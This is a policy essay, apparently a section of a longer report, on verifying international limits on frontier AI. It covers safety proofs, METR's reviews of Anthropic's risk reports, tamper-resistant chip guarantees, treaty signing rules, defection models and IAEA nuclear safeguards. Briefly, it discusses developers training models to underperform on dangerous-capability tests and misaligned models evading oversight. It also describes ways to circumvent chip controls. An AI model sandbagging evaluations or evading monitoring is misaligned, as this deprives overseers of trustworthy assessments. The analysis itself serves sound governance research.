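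Test results are limited evidence for lifting a ban. Scholefield and colleagues cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of some dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model that answers questions about viruses may still be unable to help a novice make one. Tests can therefore show that a weak model is probably safe, but not whether a strong model that passes all of them is safe. Britain's safety institute has also warned that evaluations can't yet certify a system as safe.

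A safety case can also contain proofs. Researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues expect early cases to show that a system lacks some dangerous ability, and later ones to use mathematical models and formal verification. This suggests that a treaty could require a safety case from the start and demand proofs for particular parts, such as the kill switch or the gate, once those proofs become possible.

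Consensus is harder to establish. A state that trails in AI and benefits from the ban can nearly always find a respectable scientist who still has doubts, and a state that wants the ban lifted can appoint a more optimistic panel. Unless the treaty names the experts and says how many must agree, each government can decide for itself whether the condition has been met. Requiring proof wouldn't fully solve this problem, since scientists could still disagree about the specification and the world model. But both would be written down, which should make it easier to distinguish sincere doubts from politically motivated ones.

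### What outside reviewers can establish today

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a good example of a safety argument about current models. The part on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, rests on eight main claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned across many situations without the company knowing. The report supports this with four narrower claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Whether these together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent the four lines of evidence are, which a proof checker can't determine.

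In October, three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, assessed this part in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. But they thought so mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

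The reason for the verdict matters more to the draft agreements than the verdict itself, because a ban on powerful AI applies to systems that may be capable of causing a catastrophe. A developer that wants the ban lifted therefore can't argue that its system is too weak to cause one. It has to show that a capable system will behave well or that its safeguards will hold, and METR's reviewers had the least confidence in these parts of the argument.

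Access was also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication of their review, although it removed nothing. METR had much more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a later study of how far AI is speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. Even the people who saw that evidence remained unsure how to interpret much of it. A rival government would probably see less evidence than METR did and trust it less.

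Reviewers can be useful even when they don't settle the matter. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low. METR agreed in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

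That last finding complicates the MIRI draft, because Scher and colleagues wanted states to stop before anyone had trained an AI that could do much of the work of AI development. They write that once such a system exists, governments have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which takes more intrusive measures than their draft contains. Negotiators could no longer assume that this point is far off, although reaching an early-warning threshold doesn't prove that it has arrived.

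### Waiting periods instead of proofs

Employees of AI companies have asked for something milder than a ban. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter from more than 1,100 of them, urged the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, so that slowing down would be possible.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and none of these proposals requires a safety proof.

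Amodei's waiting period would end after ninety days, regardless of what anyone had learned, unless the government intervened. Under the MIRI draft, a developer that wanted to exceed the limit would have to wait until both the United States and China agreed. Amodei's version is far easier to implement, because a country can adopt it alone and a developer can plan around it. But ninety days is short for the kind of review that METR attempted, and a government that found the evidence inconclusive would need the confidence to block a powerful company anyway.

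An earlier attempt at legislation suggests that the details would be hard to get right. A draft bill by Anthropic had leaked by late October, and Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that rules supposedly for the public would really serve the companies.

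### Whether the ban could ever end

If nobody can meet the condition for lifting a ban, the ban is in effect permanent. Aguirre's plan is especially open to this objection, because nobody can yet state the theorem that would justify raising his cap, let alone prove it. Aguirre believes that a superintelligence built along present lines would be uncontrollable, but he hopes that some general AI, built by quite different methods, might have safety properties that people could prove.

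His main answer is that waiting would be much less harmful than a mistake. If people wait until they can build such systems safely, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, but if they rush, everyone might die. He accepts that waiting would delay cures for diseases and that this is a real harm. It would fall heavily on people who are already ill, and it would grow with the length of the ban. The argument is therefore persuasive if the chance of disaster is substantial and the wait is a decade or two, but less so if the chance is tiny or the wait has no end.

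Aguirre also points out that the cap would allow much useful AI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. People could later choose to build a controllable system of the forbidden kind, "to the degree this proves possible". The ban might therefore never end, which Aguirre would evidently prefer to lifting it without good grounds.

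Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. They want states to prepare for a halt that might last decades, which leaders could shorten if alignment research went well. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might be too short. They doubt that AI could safely speed up the research by doing it, because early systems might not solve the problems quickly and more capable ones might be misaligned.

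The draft agreements' restrictions on research could hinder efforts to prove that AI is safe. The version on the book's website covers research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, since a new method might need few chips and escape the cap. But Tegmark and Omohundro want to replace neural networks with ordinary code, and Aguirre's hope depends on "totally different methods". An agency could classify such work as controlled, which would let it continue under monitoring, or ban it. A ban would close off one of the more promising ways to meet a demand for proof.

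A long ban also gives other states more time to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government might then lift the ban because it feared a rival, even though nobody had met the safety condition.

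## Chips that report or refuse workloads under a shared rulebook

A government will be reluctant to keep to a cap or ban if it suspects its rival is secretly breaking it. Each side therefore needs to know how the other is using its AI chips, but neither wants foreign engineers reading its code. One proposal is to build the checks into the chips.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which is a tamper-resistant unit on an AI chip that reports or restricts what the chip computes. ARIA commissioned the three-part study, and the original idea came from Dalrymple.

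### A small processor in a sealed case

A flexHEG has two main components. The guarantee processor is a small computer between the AI chip and everything else, so data and instructions have to pass through it. The secure enclosure is a sealed case around the chip and the processor, with sensors that detect tampering. If somebody tries to break in, the device erases its secret keys. It can also permanently disable the AI chip, for instance by blowing many microscopic fuses.

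The guarantee processor reports by attestation, using a secret key to sign statements about what the chip is running, such as that a certain model took fewer than $10^{25}$ operations to train. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the statement reveals neither the model nor the exact count. But a thief who extracted the secret key could sign false statements, so the device has to erase the key before anyone can reach it.

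Chip makers keep the designs of their AI chips secret, but the guarantee processor can be much simpler, and its designers could publish everything about it for foreign engineers to examine. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest in *Part II* of the study that it have roughly 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The guarantee processor could then repeat a random portion of the AI chip's calculations and compare the results, so nobody would have to trust the AI chip's own reports.

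Counting the operations in a large training run takes some care, because the run is spread over thousands of chips, each of which, seen alone, appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, A would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips had performed only 3,000 between them. Petrie and Aarne propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and send the whole list along with its data. The receiving chip then keeps the higher figure for each contributor. A list covering a million chips would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

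A developer could still try to hide earlier work by taking a half-trained model out of the system and bringing it back as ordinary data. To prevent this, the devices could accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had examined it or it was at least three months old. If every run had to stop at $10^{26}$ operations, reaching $10^{27}$ would require ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, which would take more than two years.

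### Reporting agreements and enforcing agreements

In *Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe two kinds of agreement that states could build on these devices. In a reporting agreement, the chips run whatever their owners want, and the owners use signed statements to show that they have kept to the agreed norms. A state that breaks the norms or stops reporting can expect the others to retaliate, most likely by no longer complying themselves.

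In an enforcing agreement, the chips block any workload that breaks the rules. For example, they might halt a training run at the compute cap unless the model had passed certain safety checks. A state could not quickly escape the rules by leaving the agreement, because its existing chips would keep applying them. It would have to manufacture new chips without the enforcement device, which would give the other parties time to react.

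Enforcement also helps when chips go missing. If chips only reported their workloads, a government could claim to have lost a shipment and install it at a secret site. Chips that refuse forbidden workloads would still refuse them there. A third option is an operating licence that an authority must renew regularly, so that a missing chip stops working when its licence expires. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down a particular company or country, whereas a common rulebook applies to everyone equally.

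Enforcement is harder to build than reporting because the device has to disable the AI chip before an attacker gets past the guarantee processor, and it must almost never do so by mistake. For reporting, it may be enough that an inspector can later see that somebody opened the case.

### Harm that does not show in the computation

States would most like to enforce a rule that chips must not run anything dangerous. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone can write this rule so that a chip can apply it by itself, because the harm often depends on what people do with the result. For example, a security team might use a model to find weaknesses in software and repair them, while a criminal might use the same model on the same software to find weaknesses to exploit. The computation and the answer could be identical, so even a better guarantee processor could not distinguish the two uses. A trusted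 third party might supply the missing context, but it would then effectively decide who could use the chips.

Rules about the computation itself are more practical. Besides enforcing a compute cap, a chip could run only approved models or block training on certain kinds of biological data. States could also require every developer to spend a minimum amount of computing power on supervising each deployed model, which would discourage them from skimping on oversight to get ahead.

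A chip could stop training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. But a developer might deliberately train the model to do badly on the test, and Petrie and colleagues say preventing this is a very difficult open problem. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest combining two kinds of agreement. Chips would block certain especially dangerous kinds of training, and states would share signed test results for other powerful models.

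Safety proofs could simplify what the chip has to do. A guarantee processor might run a proof checker and block any model that arrived without a valid proof, much as Tegmark and Omohundro want. Matching the proof to the model is a separate problem. The states would still have to agree on a specification and a world model and include both in the rulebook.

### Who signs the rules

The rules are part of the guarantee processor's firmware, the basic software that controls it. In the simplest scheme that Aarne and Petrie describe, a few major states or blocs act as approvers. Each has a secret signing key, and the manufacturer puts the matching public keys into every device. A device accepts a new version of the rules only if every approver has signed it.

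Each version also expires after a fixed period, such as three months. If the owner hasn't installed a newer version by then, the device blocks the AI chip. Without an expiry date, owners could avoid a strict new rule or a security fix by never installing it. But expiry alone would let an approver shut down every chip by refusing to sign the next version. The scheme therefore lets a smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, extend the old rules.

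Suppose three approvers are considering a new limit on training. The first would support it if the chance of disaster without it were above 1 per cent, the second above 5 per cent, and the third only above 20 per cent. Since the limit needs all three signatures, it comes into force only when the third is convinced. This is why Aarne and Petrie write that the most risk-tolerant approver dominates the system. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one will be very risk-tolerant, and also slows every decision.

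The same veto protects existing limits. If an approver proposes to relax a rule, the most cautious approver can refuse, and the old rule stays in force as long as a majority keeps extending it. The starting rules therefore matter a lot, because states might struggle to tighten permissive ones and would need unanimous consent to lift a ban, much as in the MIRI draft. Aarne and Petrie also consider an arrangement in which the rules start very strict and can only become looser. They think states might accept this after a serious incident that convinced everyone of the danger but left its extent unclear.

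Approvers can also abuse the power to extend old rules. If one signature were enough, a government could publicly sign a strict new version and then secretly extend the old one for some of its own data centres. Requiring a majority prevents this, but with three approvers, any two could refuse an extension until the third met their demands. Each chip could instead report which version it is running and never return to an earlier one, though a government could claim to have lost the chips that failed to report. Or the approvers could keep their signing keys inside devices that number every signature, which might make it impossible to sign two conflicting versions in secret.

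States could instead decide by weighted voting. If a new rule needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need at least four to block it alone. A major power with fewer than four votes might fear a rule that slowed its own chips or forced it to share its technology, so it would probably insist on a veto anyway.

A deadlock would do less damage if expired chips switched to a permanent set of basic rules instead of stopping. These rules might allow small clusters and already approved models, so that a hospital could keep using its diagnostic software. Aarne and Petrie compare such rules to a bill of rights. They expect the rules to be very hard to implement in early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

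### Trusting hardware that a rival helped to build

Any government would worry that another had hidden a weakness in the device. Outsiders have already speculated that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Publishing the design helps, but a subtle flaw can survive years of public scrutiny.

Aarne and Petrie's main suggestion for a lasting design is joint development, in which engineers from each side have to justify every choice to the others. This matters most for the enclosure, because physical security is a less mature science than cryptography and is hard to verify formally. The firmware and the logic of the guarantee processor are better suited to formal verification, so mathematical proofs could be useful for those parts even if nobody ever proves a frontier model safe.

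Blocs that cannot work together could each supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A hidden weakness in one would then be of little use unless the other had it too. Both processors would still need an enclosure that everyone trusted, perhaps nested cases, each supplied by a different bloc. The duplication might double the cost of the security hardware, from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. One bloc could also sabotage the other's chips by making its own processor disagree, which would lock them. Three processors with majority voting would reduce that risk.

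Even if the design is perfect, the factory might build something else. Aarne and Petrie want inspectors from each bloc in the factories, independent testing, and random allocation of finished devices to customers, so that a cheater could not arrange to buy a particular batch. They also propose examining a random sample of devices, perhaps one in 1,000, in great detail.

Suppose an attacker has slipped $n$ altered devices into production. Each has a 0.999 chance of escaping the sample, so the chance that at least one ends up in it is

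$$1-0.999^{n}.$$

The chance of finding at least one altered device is about 63 per cent if there are 1,000 of them, more than 99 per cent if there are 5,000, and under 10 per cent if there are 100. Sampling therefore works well against a state that wants to train a large forbidden model, which would take many altered chips. It offers almost no protection against the theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie think one compromised device might be enough. The calculation assumes that examiners recognise every altered device they examine. Sampling flexHEGs also cannot detect ordinary chips in a state's hidden data centres.

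### When breaking the agreement pays

Hardware can make cheating harder, but a state may still decide that it is worth trying. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model with two rival states or blocs to find out when it would be. They set the value of an agreement that both sides keep at 1. If one side defects, meaning that it secretly breaks the agreement, a race begins. Three quantities then matter:

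- $U(W)$ is the value of winning the race.
- $P(\text{doom})$ is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, which has a value of 0.
- $P(W\mid D)$ is the probability that the state that defected first goes on to win, if there is no catastrophe.

They also give losing the race a value of 0. The defector therefore gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and the defector wins it, so keeping the agreement is the better choice when

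$$U(W)\times(1-P(\text{doom}))\times P(W\mid D)<1.$$

Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 and that the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The limit on the defector's chance of winning is then

$$P(W\mid D)<\frac{1}{1.5\times 0.9}\approx 0.74.$$

If two equal rivals start racing at the same moment, each has about an even chance of winning. With these numbers, a state would need a considerable head start to make cheating worthwhile, and quick detection could prevent it from getting one. The 10 per cent figure is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie reason that an uncontrolled race would be more dangerous than the average future those researchers had in mind.

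*Part III* also contains a mistake. It says that if $P(\text{doom})$ is greater than $1/U(W)$, cooperation is stable however likely the defector is to win. This doesn't follow from the inequality. To find the true threshold, suppose that the defector is certain to win, so that $P(W\mid D)=1$. Defection then fails to pay only if

$$U(W)\times(1-P(\text{doom}))<1,\quad\text{or}\quad P(\text{doom})>1-\frac{1}{U(W)}.$$

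The two thresholds agree only when $U(W)$ is 2. If winning is worth 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 per cent and the published one is 67 per cent, so the paper is too pessimistic. The error is more serious when a government cares a lot about winning. If winning is worth 4 and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent, the published rule implies that the agreement is safe. But a state with only an even chance of winning would expect $4\times0.7\times0.5=1.4$ from defecting, which is more than 1. The correct threshold here is 75 per cent.

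The assumption that losing is worth nothing is also doubtful, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a nuclear war or the loss of humanity's control over AI, and most governments would surely prefer defeat. Suppose instead that losing is worth 0.5. If $p$ is the defector's chance of winning, the condition becomes

$$0.9\times\left[1.5p+0.5(1-p)\right]<1,$$

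which simplifies to $0.9\times(0.5+p)<1$, so $p$ must be below about 0.61. The table gives the limit for some other values.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | Limit if losing is worth 0 | Limit if losing is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 10% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 20% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.63 | 0.50 |

A limit below 0.5 means that a state would gain by defecting even if its equally matched rival noticed immediately. This happens if winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, none of which seems outlandish. The model shows what stability depends on, but it can't establish that an agreement would be stable, because nobody knows how a particular government values winning and losing.

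The leading state may be even harder to persuade to sign. Aarne and Petrie say that a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. But with their main values, that state would expect $1.5\times0.9\times0.8=1.08$ from racing, slightly more than the agreement offers. It would join only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if its rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to it.

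### Why reporting may hold better than enforcement

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on reports is probably more secure than one that physically blocks forbidden workloads, provided that reporting is enough to deal with the danger.

Suppose one state finds a firmware flaw that frees all its chips from the rules at once. Under an enforcing agreement, its rivals' chips would go on blocking the same workloads. The cheating state could even use its veto to stop the approvers from changing the rules, so its rivals would have to find a flaw of their own or build new chips. Under a reporting agreement, the rivals' chips have no restrictions to remove, so the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation. This keeps the cheating state's chance of winning closer to 0.5. Aarne and Petrie add that the mere possibility of such a one-sided failure might make an enforcing agreement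 unacceptable to major states.

Reporting would fail if a few hours of forbidden computation could give a state a decisive advantage, because the other states would find out too late. Aarne and Petrie considered this implausible in April 2025, but states would have to keep reviewing that judgement as AI improved. A reporting agreement could also collapse suddenly, since every party would have large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for a race. In the model, a more dangerous race makes defection less attractive, but a government could misjudge the danger and defect anyway.

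For a clause requiring safety proofs, it may be better to begin with chips that report which model they ran, and let governments decide how to respond to an unproved model. Chips that blocked every unproved model would be a much bigger step, and if they had a flaw, a party that cheated by exploiting it could be the only one able to run unproved models.

### Prototypes and laws so far

When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, the technology was at an early stage. One flexHEG prototype took detailed measurements of a chip's power consumption. Nvidia had an early version of confidential computing, which encrypts data in use and can attest to the software on a machine. It worked on only one server at a time, and Nvidia didn't claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, an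 American security standard for cryptographic hardware. An enclosure for an AI chip has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant gives an attacker a possible way in. Petrie and Aarne thought that a determined state could probably defeat even the best enclosures then available.

They wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build the device into new AI chips and for those chips to displace older ones at the frontier. A manufacturer that started now would finish between 2030 and 2034. Fitting the device to existing machines, for example by replacing the card that connects them to the network, would be faster, but an attacker might find it easier to separate the device from the chip.

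Petrie and colleagues expected American export controls to create some of the first demand for such hardware, and Congress is now considering one such control, the Chip Security Act. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Act would require exporters to make such smuggling detectable. On 3 December, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence package (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach the Act and two related bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress had not yet passed the package.

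The Chip Security Act would require much less than a flexHEG. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee approved in March, under which exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be hardware, firmware, software or a periodic audit at the customer's site. Rehman objects that the text doesn't require random inspections, so a customer could hide evidence before the auditors arrived.

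Chip makers have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal writes that the software can track processors for American government audits.

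These measures would show the United States where a chip is, but under a treaty on safety proofs all the parties would need to see what the chip is running. The measures are also one-sided. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China opposed the plan to put the three bills into the defence package in July. Petrie and colleagues hoped that early use in export control would reveal flaws and build trust in the technology. It may well reveal flaws, but China is unlikely to trust a tracking system that its rival introduced to keep it from getting chips, and would have good reason to insist on a jointly built design.

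## Nuclear safeguards: accounting for material and finding what was not declared

States that would not trust a tracking system run by a rival might accept one run by an international agency. The usual model is the IAEA, whose inspectors already enter sensitive plants in countries that distrust one another. Its safeguards combine accounting, inspections and analysis. They work fairly well on material that a state has declared, but they missed a large undeclared weapons programme in Iraq.

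### How inspectors check declared material

Most states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards under a standard agreement, usually called INFCIRC/153 after the document that contains it, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972). A state that signs accepts checks on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, "for the exclusive purpose of verifying that such material is not diverted" to nuclear explosives.

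The checks begin before a plant handles any nuclear material. The state sends the agency the plant's design, and inspectors compare the building with the drawings, looking for anything that would let material leave unseen, such as a pipe missing from the drawings. They divide the plant into areas and choose the points where the operator will measure material entering or leaving each one. From then on, the state reports every change in its stock, and inspectors compare these reports with the operator's books and their own measurements.

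Between visits, the agency relies on seals and cameras. A seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows whether someone has. Safeguards don't physically block a diversion, which makes them a reporting agreement in the terms Aarne and Petrie use for chips.

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they also sample at random, as Iran's 1974 agreement with the IAEA expressly provides. Suppose a store holds 500 cans, each filled with 2 kilograms of plutonium, and a thief has taken 8 kilograms by emptying four of them. Inspectors would have to check about 264 cans, more than half the store, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty can. Sealing the cans after the first count saves most of this work on later visits.

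The central calculation is a stocktaking exercise, called a material balance:

$$\text{material unaccounted for}=\text{opening stock}+\text{receipts}-\text{shipments}-\text{closing stock}$$

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 400, ships 390 and has 127 left at the end. The material unaccounted for is

$$120+400-390-127=3\text{ kilograms}.$$

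Somebody may have taken the missing plutonium, but plutonium also sticks to the inside of pipes, and every measurement has some error. If the combined errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 kilograms, a gap this large would appear by chance in about 2 per cent of balances, so the inspectors would want an explanation.

### How much material matters, and how soon

The agency judges such gaps using a unit called the significant quantity. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, gives the official definition: roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This amount allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that will sustain a chain reaction.

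Each material also has a timeliness goal, which is how quickly inspectors should detect that a significant quantity is missing. The goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state has already built and tested everything else.

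| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal | Reason for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month | Days or weeks of processing would be enough |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month | The same |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months | Somebody must first extract it from intensely radioactive fuel |
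| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year | It needs further enrichment |

The figure for uranium-235 is higher than the one for plutonium because a uranium bomb needs more material. Critics have long said both figures are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and a skilled designer could probably build one with less.

Accounting alone can be too imprecise to protect a large plant. If inspectors want to catch a theft 95 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm in no more than 5 per cent of balances, the smallest theft they can reliably catch is about 3.3 standard deviations. At the fuel plant that is about 5 kilograms, less than one significant quantity. At a plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, with an annual balance and a standard deviation of 1 per cent of that amount, it is about 260 kilograms, or more than thirty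 significant quantities. At such plants the agency has to take balances more often and depend more on cameras and seals.

### What Iraq hid

Iraq had a standard safeguards agreement from 1972. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared, and found that the accounts balanced.

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear weapons work and let the IAEA search anywhere. Iraq at first denied having a weapons programme. In June, Iraqi guards near Fallujah fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a convoy of lorries carrying away large equipment. The equipment belonged to calutrons, machines that use powerful magnets to separate uranium-235 from ordinary uranium. The United States had used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima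 bomb but later abandoned them as inefficient, so few experts were looking for them. Iraq could also make many of the parts at home without alerting export-control officials.

In July, Iraq admitted that it had been working on three methods of enrichment. It had begun running calutrons at a large plant at Tarmiya and was building a second plant elsewhere. In September, another team of inspectors found papers in Baghdad that described work on a bomb design, and Iraqi forces kept the team in a car park for four days to get the papers back. Iraq had also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium at Tuwaitha, the site that inspectors had been visiting.

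The inspectors had missed all this mainly because they were checking a list that Iraq had written. Tuwaitha had dozens of buildings, and on routine visits they entered only the few that held declared material. The secret enrichment programme used uranium that was never in the accounts, so checking the accounts could not reveal it. The standard agreement allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency had not used them to look for hidden sites and had little information about where to look.

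Declared material was also at risk of diversion. In 1995, after a senior official defected, Iraq admitted that it had planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and build a single bomb within months. Inspectors had checked the fuel in November 1990 and found it in place. American bombing in January 1991 interrupted the plan, and nobody knows whether inspectors would have discovered it in time.

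### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA concluded from Iraq, and from later events in North Korea, that it also had to look for undeclared material and activities. It could do some of this under existing agreements, but it needed new legal powers for the rest. In May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its safeguards agreement.

A state with the protocol has to declare much more, including its uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it involves no nuclear material. It must also declare the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, according to a summary by NTI, an American nuclear security organisation. To hide a programme that needs any of these, the state now has to make a false declaration, which inspectors can check against satellite images, trade records and other states' export reports.

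Inspectors can then visit places that hold no declared material, under what the protocol calls complementary access. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can take environmental samples there, usually by wiping surfaces with a cotton cloth. Processing uranium releases tiny particles that settle on walls and floors and are very hard to clean off. A laboratory can measure the mix of isotopes in a single particle, which shows how enriched the uranium is. If a plant's owner declared enrichment to 5 per cent, one particle at 60 per cent is enough to start an investigation.

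The protocol is voluntary. The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force on 30 June 2025, and that 144 of them also had a protocol. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that Guinea and Somalia have since joined them, which makes at least 146. The agency has concluded for 75 states that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, including any that the state might have failed to declare. It is still working towards that conclusion for another 63.

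Saudi Arabia has not signed the protocol, and a planned nuclear agreement with the United States would not require it to. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was content with the deal (Murphy 2026, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*). It allows inspections at two hours' notice, but only at declared sites (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*). Such inspections would not have exposed Tarmiya, which was undeclared.

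Nuclear verification costs surprisingly little. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates it €171.4 million of a €436.1 million operating budget for 2026. But members don't always pay their contributions, and the EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts the unpaid amount at €124.2 million, nearly a third of what the agency asked for in 2025.

### Iran since the 2025 strikes

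In June 2025, Iran had 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten and a half significant quantities. Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency.

Inspectors have not seen that uranium since. In June, Grossi told the IAEA's board that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge", meaning that it had no unbroken record of where the material was (IAEA, 2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November that the only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. This gap has now lasted nearly eighteen months, compared with a timeliness goal of one month for highly enriched uranium.

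The agency has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began that morning. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and since both have vetoes there, action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran denies breaking its obligations and blames the attacks for the loss of access. Iran's president has said the country would accept inspections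 as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

The veto would matter even more for an AI agreement, because the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, could each block Security Council action if an agency reported it for a violation. A government might also hesitate to declare its data centres after seeing a country bomb an enemy's nuclear sites that inspectors had been visiting. A gap in monitoring would also be harder to repair. If Iran let inspectors back in, they could weigh the uranium and compare it with the old record, but nobody can count the copies of a model that a developer made during a break in inspections.

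### What could take the place of plutonium

The material balance works because uranium and plutonium don't multiply when somebody moves them. A trained AI model is a file. A developer that starts with one copy, receives none and sends one to a customer still has one, so the balance is

$$1+0-1-1=-1.$$

On paper a copy has appeared from nowhere, which is in fact what happened.

AI chips are well suited to accounting because each has a serial number and can be in only one place. An agency could keep a balance of chips without the measurement error that occurs at a plutonium plant. If a company began with 100,000 chips, received 20,000, sold 5,000 and could show inspectors 114,000, then 1,000 would be missing, and the agency would know which ones. This would help the agency detect undeclared systems, but it would do little to show whether a declared data centre is running the model that has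 a safety proof, because the same chips could run a model without one.

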